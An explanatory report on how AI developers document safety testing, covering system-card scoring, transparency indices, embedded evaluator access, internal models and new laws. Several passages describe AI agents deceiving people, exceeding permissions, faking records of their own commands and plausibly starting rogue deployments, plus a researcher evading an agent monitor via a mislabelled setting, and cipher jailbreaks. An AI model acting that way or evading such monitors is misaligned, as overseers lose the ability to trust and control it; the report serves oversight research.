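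For most tests, two of them scored the report independently. All three then discussed the differences, and in a few cases settled them by majority vote. They also sent their judgments to the companies for comment. They gave these figures for particular tests:

| Report | Test | Applicable criteria at least partly met | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Errors in laboratory procedures, open-ended | 11 of 20 | 55% |
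| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Practical biology questions (its best result) | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology, and a proxy for weapons knowledge (its joint best results) | 5 of 19 | 26% |

These figures count partial credit as full credit, so they make the reports look more complete than STREAM's own scoring would. Google met about a quarter of the criteria on its best-described tests, roughly half the share that Anthropic and OpenAI met on theirs.

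The companies could improve their reports a good deal by copying each other. Reed and colleagues combined the best treatment of each criterion from the three reports, and found that the combined report would at least partly meet 16 of 23 criteria and fully meet eight of those. The total is 23 rather than 28, probably because they counted each set of alternative criteria once.

Model reports fairly often included basic facts about how the developer had elicited the model's abilities, but other details appeared in only some reports. For example, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used a form of SecureBio's virology test, but only Google gave confidence intervals, which show how far a score might vary by chance. Only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores.

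OpenAI was inconsistent even within its o3 report. It explained that it had made a test of laboratory procedures harder by removing the multiple-choice answers. For the virology test, it mentioned that the model had to choose a single answer but did not discuss how this might affect the result. On that version, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio later tested both models on its recommended version, which requires them to select every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. SecureBio published that recommendation only after the o3 report, but OpenAI could still have warned that the easier version might no longer distinguish between strong models.

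None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. Reed and colleagues drew attention to three of them:

- **Sample questions.** Without one, readers have little idea of how hard a private test is or how closely it resembles the threat.
- **Full details of elicitation.** The developers gave some account of their prompts and tools, but not enough for a reader to judge whether a better attempt would have produced a higher score.
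- **Results that would have changed the conclusion.** Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not explain how many a model would have to cross, or in what combination, before the company rated it as more dangerous.

A safety claim is hardest to check when the developer has not committed to which results would count as dangerous, because it can then explain away almost any score. For example, readers had no such standard against which to check Google's unchanged conclusion about Gemini 2.5 Pro's cyber abilities.

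The study covers only three reports, one field of risk and one kind of test. Its scores depend on the judgment of three people who had also helped to write the standard. They acknowledged that reasonable readers might score some items differently. Only one of them made the first assessment of Google's report, though all three reviewed it.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) supports the overall ranking of Anthropic and Google. It rates the detail on chemical and biological tests as high for Claude Opus 4 and moderate for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and lists no such tests for DeepSeek's R1. The two reviews disagree only about Google's human baselines, since the institute credits the company with some.

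Reed and colleagues thought reports were becoming more detailed. OpenAI's 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra fits that impression, because its account of the virology test includes many of the details that STREAM asks for.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers much more than safety tests. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score each company on 100 indicators, each worth one point. In the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), 34 indicators cover the resources used to build the company's flagship model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects.

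The team asks companies to submit a report on their own practices, scores it, and gives the companies a chance to clarify. It scored 13 companies in 2025. Six of them, including Anthropic and xAI, did not prepare a report, so the team gathered the information itself with help from AI agents and checked what the agents found.

The average score was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Google lost six points and finished in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36. Based on the published figures, Google and the three companies nearest to it, Anthropic, Amazon and OpenAI, averaged about 40.

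The fall in the average score since 2024 overstates how much less transparent companies have become. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed the indicators and, by its own account, raised the standard for several of them. It also added four companies that scored between 14 and 32. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall.

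Some of the decline is real. Wan and colleagues found cases where a company had stopped disclosing something it used to disclose. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31.

Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, how people use the models and the effects of that use. Google scored zero on the four indicators for basic information about the model. One of these requires companies to disclose the model's size and architecture as well as the kinds of input and output it handles, so Google's partial descriptions of Gemini earned no credit.

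Disclosure of training data has shown little sign of improvement. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz looked for the training-data summaries that EU law requires and found none from the leading developers (*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, 2026). They reviewed five summaries from smaller developers, mostly open-source projects, and four met their standard.

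Wan and colleagues reached much the same conclusion about safety tests as Reed and colleagues. Companies publish many evaluations, but often without enough detail for others to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions.

### Why length is a poor measure

System cards have become very long. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 has 212 pages (ypyl, 2026, *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card*), and the one for Opus 4.7, two months later, has 232 (plzai, *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*). In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) counted about 476,000 words in 22 recent model and system cards. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, which would take most people at least two hours to read.

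Much of this length doesn't help outsiders check a safety conclusion. Adding fifty pages of coding scores, for example, would not make a developer's biology results any clearer. Campsie and colleagues found that some cards concentrate on capability benchmarks and others on safety tests, the model's behaviour or the decision to release it.

Even a long section on testing can omit essential details. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 card has 16 pages on chemical and biological tests, of which the Future of Life Institute counted more than ten. Yet even the best-described benchmark met fewer than half of the applicable STREAM criteria. When McCaslin and colleagues wrote example answers, they found that a few sentences were enough to meet many of the criteria. Adding the experts' average score, the margin of error and a sample question for each test would lengthen a 200-page card only slightly.

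A better measure is whether readers can follow the argument. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi suggests that they should be able to trace it from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards, and finally to the remaining risk. He examined cards and reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and argues that if one of those links is missing, even a candid and detailed document can amount to a summary of the company's own judgment.

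### Why results are hard to compare

Developers divide the risks differently. These are the divisions in three recent documents:

| Document | Risks assessed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 (under its scaling policy) | Chemical and biological weapons; automated AI research; high-stakes misalignment |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; AI research; harmful manipulation; misalignment (exploratory) |
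| xAI, Grok 4.20 | Malicious use; loss of control; and, as dual-use capabilities, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation |

Google and xAI assess manipulation, but it is not among the three risks that Anthropic assessed under its policy. Anthropic and Google list automated AI research as a risk, but xAI does not. Anthropic also publishes cyber results in a separate part of its cards.

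Tests with the same name may differ too. OpenAI published virology scores of 59% for o3 and 55.78% for the newer Astra, but on different versions of the test. The 59% is from the easier, single-answer version. On the harder version, which Astra took, o3 scored 44%, so Astra is probably better. Grok 4's score isn't comparable with either model's, because xAI left out the questions with pictures.

Campsie and colleagues list other conditions that vary between developers, such as the tools a model can use, how long it can reason and which part of a benchmark it takes. They also point out that replacing a test that has become too easy with a harder one separates the new models better but breaks the comparison with older ones. Developers do share some tests. Anthropic and OpenAI both used the hacking benchmarks ExploitBench and ExploitGym, Anthropic for Claude Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI for Astra,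 but a fair comparison would still require the same conditions.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers of frontier models rarely publish results on responsible AI benchmarks, and that nobody has the standardised data needed to track fairness, privacy or explainability over time.

Two specialists in corporate reporting, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), argue in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that AI companies should adopt principles from financial and environmental reporting by covering the same topics in the same formats as one another and using the same methods from year to year. Wallace works for the Partnership on AI, which publishes disclosure recommendations, and Allison-Hope advises it, so both have a stake in the proposal. They also think that one report cannot serve everyone, since investors, governments and researchers make different decisions.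 This is compatible with STREAM's single-document rule because that rule covers only the evidence for a safety test.

Tests could still differ under STREAM, but readers would be able to see when two scores came from different versions of a test and avoid comparing them.

### Withholding sensitive details

Developers have good reasons to keep some details private. A description of how testers got past a model's safeguards could help an attacker do the same, and a test question about making a pathogen more dangerous may contain useful information. If a developer publishes a whole test, future models may train on the questions, by accident or on purpose, and the test will stop measuring ability.

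McCaslin and colleagues let a developer leave out a sensitive detail without losing credit if the developer shares it with an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and says so in its report. The independent party must then provide a statement about what it saw. The same arrangement can cover proprietary methods.

Developers can also black out part of a sample question. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented question on modifying a pathogen. They hide the pathogen, the trait and the laboratory steps, but show what a full answer must cover and where the question ranks in difficulty. Publishing a single question this way reveals little to an attacker, and Reed and colleagues argue that it is much less likely to spoil the test than publishing the whole test.

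Most of the missing information is not sensitive. An attacker gains nothing from the experts' average score, the margin of error, the number of graders or the time staff had to consider the results. The experts' scores that Google left out were already public. Withholding thresholds is also hard to justify on security grounds, because a number such as 31% does not help anyone make a weapon. Security is therefore a poor explanation for SpaceXAI's decision to describe Grok 4.5 as "sub-threshold" without giving the threshold.

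The case for secrecy is strongest for the details of elicitation, so a statement from an independent party would help most there. To trust that statement, readers need to know who the party is and what it examined. Google did not name its testers of Gemini 3 Pro, so they could not provide such a statement. METR's summary in the Claude Opus 5.5 card comes closer, because METR put its name to it and stated what it had not checked.

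## What outsiders can and cannot check without a report

In February 2025, anyone could use the Gemini 2.0 models through Google's app and developer tools. With that access, an outside evaluator could run any public benchmark, send harmful requests and count the refusals, or hide instructions in a document and check whether a model followed them. A failure found this way doesn't need Google's confirmation, because a model that leaks a passport number in a realistic test could probably leak one to a real attacker.

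A good result is harder to interpret, especially for severe risks. Suppose the evaluator asked 2.0 Pro about biological weapons and got vague answers. The model might lack the knowledge, its safety training might have taught it to withhold the knowledge, or the evaluator's prompts might be poor. Google's own test results could have helped distinguish these explanations, but Google had not yet published any for Gemini 2.0.

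### The missing facts

The public did not know which severe-risk tests Google had run. If a developer publishes nothing about radiological weapons, for example, it may have tested for that risk and found nothing worrying, or it may not have tested for it at all. The Gemini 1.5 report had been useful even where the testing was incomplete, because it showed that all the dangerous capability tests used only text. An outside group could then have chosen to test the model with pictures of laboratory work.

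Readers also need to know how hard the testers tried. If a model solves a hacking challenge in 5% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 40% for 10 attempts and 92% for 50. Two careful teams could therefore test the same model and disagree about whether it can solve the challenge. The prompts and tools also affect the results, and an outsider who knows none of these details can't explain why two results differ.

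A test result also applies to a particular version of a model. Google released 2.0 Flash as an experimental model in December 2024 and later replaced it with a stable version, so results from the first might not hold for the second. Even a model that keeps its name can change considerably, as the later rise in 1.5 Pro's hacking scores suggests.

An outside evaluator can normally test only the released product, with its safeguards. If the model refuses a question, the evaluator cannot tell whether it knows the answer. On one of OpenAI's tests of laboratory knowledge, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 63% to 90% when refusals counted as correct. Any knowledge hidden by refusals matters if somebody steals the weights or finds a jailbreak. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that some evaluators have tested versions of models without the usual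 refusals, but members of the public cannot normally get these versions.

A report might not have shown exactly how close Gemini 2.0 came to an alert threshold, because Google does not publish those thresholds. That distance matters because a model just below a threshold needs new tests sooner than one far below it. In a report, Google could still have said whether the models crossed a threshold, as it later did for 2.5 Pro.

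The evaluator could conclude only that one version of the product, with its safeguards on, had given no dangerous help in the tests tried so far. That is useful to know, but it falls far short of showing that the model could not give such help.

### Effects on later testing and oversight

Few organisations can test for severe risks, and their staff have limited time. A published report helps them avoid repeating the developer's work and follow up anything odd. Google's claim about Kalamang, for instance, gave Aycock and colleagues a specific ability to investigate. Researchers interested in prompt injection had no comparable claim to start from for 2.0 Flash in February 2025. They could have discovered that one kind of attack on an email assistant nearly always worked, but only by guessing which attacks to try.

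Missing results also make it harder to track progress. Suppose a dangerous capability score rises from 10% to 50% over two generations, and nobody publishes the score in between. The score may have risen 20 points each time, or all 40 in the last step. Google's method of inferring a new model's safety from an older model's results works only if the steps are small, and outsiders need the missing score to check whether they are. They can partly fill the gap by running public benchmarks on the middle model while it is still available, but they can't run Google's private tests.

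Outsiders also need the results to hold a developer to its safety framework. Without the results, outsiders can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold in the framework, let alone whether the developer then responded as it had promised.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a good example because METR read both the public and private versions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up from AI, but of less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

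METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who had read only the public version would have had much less reason to suspect this.

### Government testing and private disclosure

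Government institutes can run some checks that the public cannot. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, non-public versions of the classifiers that filter dangerous requests. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes found prompt injection weaknesses, ways to disguise requests with ciphers, and universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request. The companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards, which benefited users who never saw the results.

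Outside testing replaces a public report only if somebody publishes enough of the findings. Google's outside testers examined 2.0 Pro, but Google gave no separate account of what they found. With 2.5 Pro, Google gave AISI access only after the public release and took months to confirm that it had. Government testers may have learned a lot in such cases, but their work didn't inform a hospital deciding whether to use the model.

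A developer can also show confidential material to an independent reviewer who then publishes an opinion. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR published its original review and an updated one, which anticipated changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report. The public still had to trust METR about the confidential evidence, but it had a second opinion from a reviewer who had seen it.

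### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they used those models in their own work. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR claims that no other independent study of how AI development could lead to catastrophe has been as rigorous. METR is judging its own work here, but few other assessments have had access to internal models at four competing companies.

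The report examined the risk that AI agents working inside a company would deliberately cause harm. METR asked whether the agents could do so, whether they would try, and whether the company's safeguards would stop them. It used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's own infrastructure and working out how to mimic sunlight. It also collected incidents from system cards and the companies' private reports, and sent the companies a detailed questionnaire.

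METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running by themselves without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

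Agents could complete some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but they were much weaker at strategy and stealth. To finish hard tasks, or appear to have finished them, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

One METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic, trying to defeat the software that monitors the company's agents. The software covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and changing a single setting removed the label. It also missed the work of subagents, which other agents start. As Charnock and colleagues recount, METR described the labelling flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. An evaluator with only public access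 could hardly have found it. However, METR noted that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered his notes and brainstorming, so they would be very hard for current models to defeat.

The companies kept some control over publication. According to a thread by METR reproduced in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR prepared a private report for each company, which could then approve the non-public evidence METR used. A company can therefore withhold the evidence behind a conclusion without changing the conclusion. METR's main conclusions are also about AI companies in general, so they can't replace a report on a particular Gemini model.

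### Embedded assessments

In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed making embedded assessments routine. In these, independent evaluators usually work in the developer's offices, with access to systems, staff and documents comparable to that of employees who do similar work. Banks, nuclear plants and meat producers already have resident or on-site inspectors.

The proposal's main argument is that some risks depend on how a company uses a model, and evaluators who test the model through an API cannot see that use. For example, a model may be able to escape from a test environment, but the danger also depends on its permissions, what the monitors cover and how quickly someone reads their warnings. The company could build a copy of its systems for outsiders, but they would struggle to verify that it was accurate, and the real systems change constantly.

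METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had already tested the idea at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million messages, and estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used techniques for faking the record of their own commands. The evaluators could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents. They planned to spend two days on site but spent six, and the AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000.

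Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and the evaluator would state whether any redaction affected the conclusions. The developer would then publish its response to the recommendations, and its board or a similar body would consider any serious unresolved concerns.

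They acknowledge that developers may worry about leaks, legal exposure and staff time, but think the benefits substantially outweigh the risks. Experience so far supports their view that access is valuable, though both pilots were short and examined only part of a company's activity. It provides less support for continuous assessment, which was still untested.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give METR employee-like access. OpenAI followed on 16 November, announcing four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms vary widely. The table draws on CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* for Anthropic, and mainly on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*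 (2026) for OpenAI.

| Company and evaluator | Subject | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
| Anthropic, SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
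| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect it | Four months; OpenAI can withhold information on technical, security or commercial grounds and chooses the staff whom Apollo can interview |
| OpenAI, METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
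| OpenAI, Transluce | OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
| OpenAI, Goodfire | Models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

Mother Jones argues that an investigation is not truly independent if OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators can examine. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was pleased with the choice of evaluators but thought the arrangements fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. Both criticisms seem fair, because a company that chooses the interviewees can steer evaluators away from the most worried staff.

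Publication terms for outside evaluators can improve through negotiation. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published, and CNA later carried an account that Anthropic had become more open during the talks. The final terms allow METR to publicly question a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed.

### Models that stay inside the company

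A developer that publishes reports only when it releases models doesn't report on the models it keeps for internal use. The reporting pledge in the White House commitments also covers only public releases. Yet developers give internal models some of their most sensitive work, and often use them for months before any release.

An April 2026 paper by Charnock and colleagues focuses on models that do "privileged" tasks, such as AI research, safety testing, producing training data or maintaining the company's core systems. A compromised or misaligned model in such a role could manipulate safety research, plant weaknesses in code or corrupt the next model's training data. The definition includes models also sold to the public, because the public product's card may include little about what the same model does inside the company.

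METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR had access to scores from three unreleased models whose training had finished between July and October. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on an index of capabilities had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

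In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The internal scores of unreleased models made that reading much harder to defend. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its scaling policy. Anthropic's system cards could not have settled the question, because the newest models did not have any.

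The April paper suggests what a developer should disclose about its internal models in four areas: capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. Charnock and colleagues would start with four questions that they think offer large benefits at little cost to the company:

- Which worrying behaviours does the developer monitor, and how would it respond to them?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models in the relevant fields?
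- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of the changes to the training process does a human expert review, and by what method?

A developer could conveniently describe its use of internal models in its system cards, but it might still leave out uses unconnected with a particular release. Charnock and colleagues therefore prefer a separate report every 90 days, or sooner if that use changes significantly. If little has changed, the new report can mostly reaffirm the old one. METR also came to prefer periodic assessments of a company to ones tied to a single release, at least for the risk of misalignment.

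### The case against relying on public reports

Publishing details of a company's defences could help people defeat them. Anthropic gives misuse as one of its reasons for using evaluators instead of publishing everything, and the April paper adds that a misaligned model might learn from a published description how to evade its own monitors. Both risks are real but apply to only some of a report's contents. Charnock and colleagues distinguish between general methods for shaping a model's behaviour, which usually reveal no specific weakness, and the design of particular safeguards, which might. The test date, model version and number of attempts are harmless by comparison, and the evaluator of Gemini 2.0 lacked all three. STREAM allows developers to leave out sensitive details if an independent party checks them.

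Trade secrets are a stronger objection. METR was free to share the main conclusions of its October assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would harm the company commercially and give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

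McCandlish's argument is plausible for the methods behind faster research, but much weaker for the kind of results missing for Gemini 2.0. Google published prompt injection rates and some dangerous capability scores for the 2.0 models in May and June 2025, while withholding the models' size and the amount of their training data. It evidently thought it could release safety results without giving away its methods. The April paper also suggests compromises for information that is sensitive only temporarily or only in detail. A developer could show it to regulators first and publish it after a short delay, or give a summary figure. For example, Anthropic has disclosed that its staff reported a fourfold average gain in productivity from Claude Mythos Preview, without revealing how they used it.

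Reports also take time and money, and a developer might have to delay a release to finish one. Charnock and colleagues leave a full analysis of the costs to later work, but expect most of them to come from setting up the process, since much of the material already exists. For 2.0 Flash, Google said it had run its framework tests before the release, so the remaining work was mainly writing up the results. OpenAI and Anthropic published long cards on release day in September 2026, and Google has published shorter ones on release day for most of its recent models. Cards written quickly can contain errors, and OpenAI had to correct Astra's health scores nearly three weeks later. Even so, a corrected card is more useful to early users than one that comes out four months after the model.

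The most serious weakness of public reports is that developers grade themselves. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic, but the monitors that read its models' chains of thought did not run on the hacking evaluations that led to the attack on Hugging Face. The figure may have been accurate as an average, but readers could not tell from it that the missed traffic included such dangerous work. The April paper acknowledges that outsiders often cannot verify a report, but says developers have little incentive to mislead because a published claim leaves a written record. That seems optimistic, since Anthropic's wording about a factor of two could give readers the wrong impression without being false.

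Even a self-written report gives outsiders something to test. Readers of the Gemini 2.5 Pro card could see that two of its figures for AI research did not fit together. METR could criticise Anthropic's wording because Anthropic had committed itself to a public version. If a developer publishes nothing, it can make the same mistakes without anyone outside noticing.

Some would conclude that developers should show the evidence to qualified evaluators without publishing the details. Giving evaluators deep access has produced better evidence on some questions. METR said this access allowed the Frontier Risk Report to put an upper limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed, and the flaws in Anthropic's monitoring came to light because a researcher worked inside the company.

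But private disclosure leaves out most of the people who use these documents. A company that connected 2.0 Flash to its email in February 2025 needed to know how often prompt injection worked, which a verdict on rogue deployments would not have shown. Private disclosure also works only if the evaluators can speak freely. Reviewers in Anthropic's lowest tier of access need the company's permission to publish, so the public might never learn of a finding that Anthropic disliked. Even METR, with much stronger rights, had to ask readers to trust its conclusions without seeing the main evidence. Public reports and private access serve different purposes, so a developer that offers one still has good reason to provide the other.

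### Whether a missing report has caused harm

No known case links an attack, injury or financial loss to the missing report on Gemini 2.0, and the same seems to be true of GPT-4.1, Llama 4 and Grok 4. Critics of those releases mostly argued that poor documentation breaks promises, weakens scrutiny and makes future harm more likely. These are arguments about risk, and a company that published nothing could correctly reply that nobody has shown that anyone was harmed.

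The loss of information is well documented. People used Gemini 2.0 Flash for more than five months before Google published its prompt injection rates. Outsiders could not check the Gemini 2.0 results that Google later cited in its case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Governments and companies learned roughly a month late that 2.5 Pro had crossed an alert threshold for cyberattacks.

The attack on Hugging Face caused real damage, and it involved models that OpenAI was using internally. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI said it "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research" as a result. But the immediate causes were weak containment and a gap in monitoring. A public report on internal models might have led an outsider to ask whether the monitors covered hacking tests, or it might have repeated the reassuring figure of 0.1%. Nobody can know which, so the attack is better evidence for inspecting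 a company's systems than for publishing more about its models.

Any harm from the missing reports would be hard to trace, so the lack of a known victim is only weak evidence that there was none. A business whose assistant leaked an email in early 2025 might have blamed the attacker or its own software. To connect the leak with the missing report, an investigator would have to show that Google already had the prompt injection figures and that the business would have chosen a different model or added protection if it had seen them.

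## Laws that now require documentation

When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, only voluntary commitments called for a report, and they set no deadline. Legal duties have since taken effect in the EU and California, and New York and Illinois will follow on 1 January 2027. The three state laws require a developer to publish a summary of its safety results by the day it deploys a model. The EU requires more detailed documentation, but most of it goes to regulators. The US government can also examine some models before release under a voluntary arrangement, but it does not have to publish what it finds.

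### The EU AI Act

The act's rules on general-purpose models cover every company that places one on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to a European Commission Q&A. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, but for models already on the market by then, they apply from 2 August 2027 (European Commission, 2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro is one of these older models.

The main provision is Article 53. activeMind.legal's *Article 53* gives part of the legal text and INNOQ's *Article 53* summarises the rest. A provider must:

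- write technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation results, keep it up to date, and give it on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- give information to companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems;
- comply with copyright rules;
- publish a summary of the training data.

The public is entitled only to the training-data summary. In March 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues could not find one from any leading developer. Companies that build products on a model are entitled to more, subject to protection of the provider's trade secrets. Paragraph 7 of *Article 53* requires regulators to keep what they receive confidential. *Annex XI*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets minimum contents for the technical documentation "as appropriate to the size and risk profile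 of the model", so a provider has some room to argue about how much detail it owes. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk.

The act defines systemic risk as risk from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider of such a model has further duties to assess and reduce the risk.

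A code of practice, which DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* dates to 10 July 2025, turns these duties into two documents. The Model Documentation Form is a template for the technical documentation and marks which items go to regulators and which to companies building on the model. In the Safety and Security Model Report, required for models with systemic risk, the provider explains to the AI Office how it assessed the risks and why it considers them acceptable. This report must also cover the model's "use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models" (quoted by Charnock and colleagues).

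The code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign it must show in some other way that it complies with the act. Signatories need to publish a summary of the model report only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The public may therefore never see the fullest safety document that European law calls for.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act delayed this power until 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began.

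### California's SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers "frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

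A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, and review it every year. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

The law also requires a transparency report on each new or substantially modified frontier model, "before, or concurrently with," its deployment. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took under the framework. It may include all this in a system card or model card.

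SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. Ordinary prompt injection rates, memorization rates and tests for unfair bias mostly fall outside this definition. Google's documents on Gemini 3 Pro lack all three, and SB 53 would not require Google to add them.

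Some documents go only to the state. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. These summaries and reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but the office must publish anonymised information on incidents each year from 2027.

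A developer may redact trade secrets from the public documents, along with anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers for missing documents, materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and failure to follow their own frameworks. In 2025, Drew reported that xAI had released a coding model in violation of its framework, which was a voluntary commitment at the time. The same conduct could now lead to a penalty. Because each company writes its own framework, however, the law also gives companies a reason to write one that is easy to satisfy.

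The computing threshold identifies which models need a report more clearly than the White House commitments do. OpenAI skipped a card for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", but under SB 53 the model's rank among its rivals would not matter. However, developers no longer publish how much computing power they use, so outsiders often can't tell whether the law covers a model. The legislature seems to have recognized this problem, since it told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year and to consider whether people outside the company can verify who is covered.

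### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment replacing most of it on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the official code in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

The amended text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's thresholds, transparency report and definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. The main differences concern enforcement:

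- Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.
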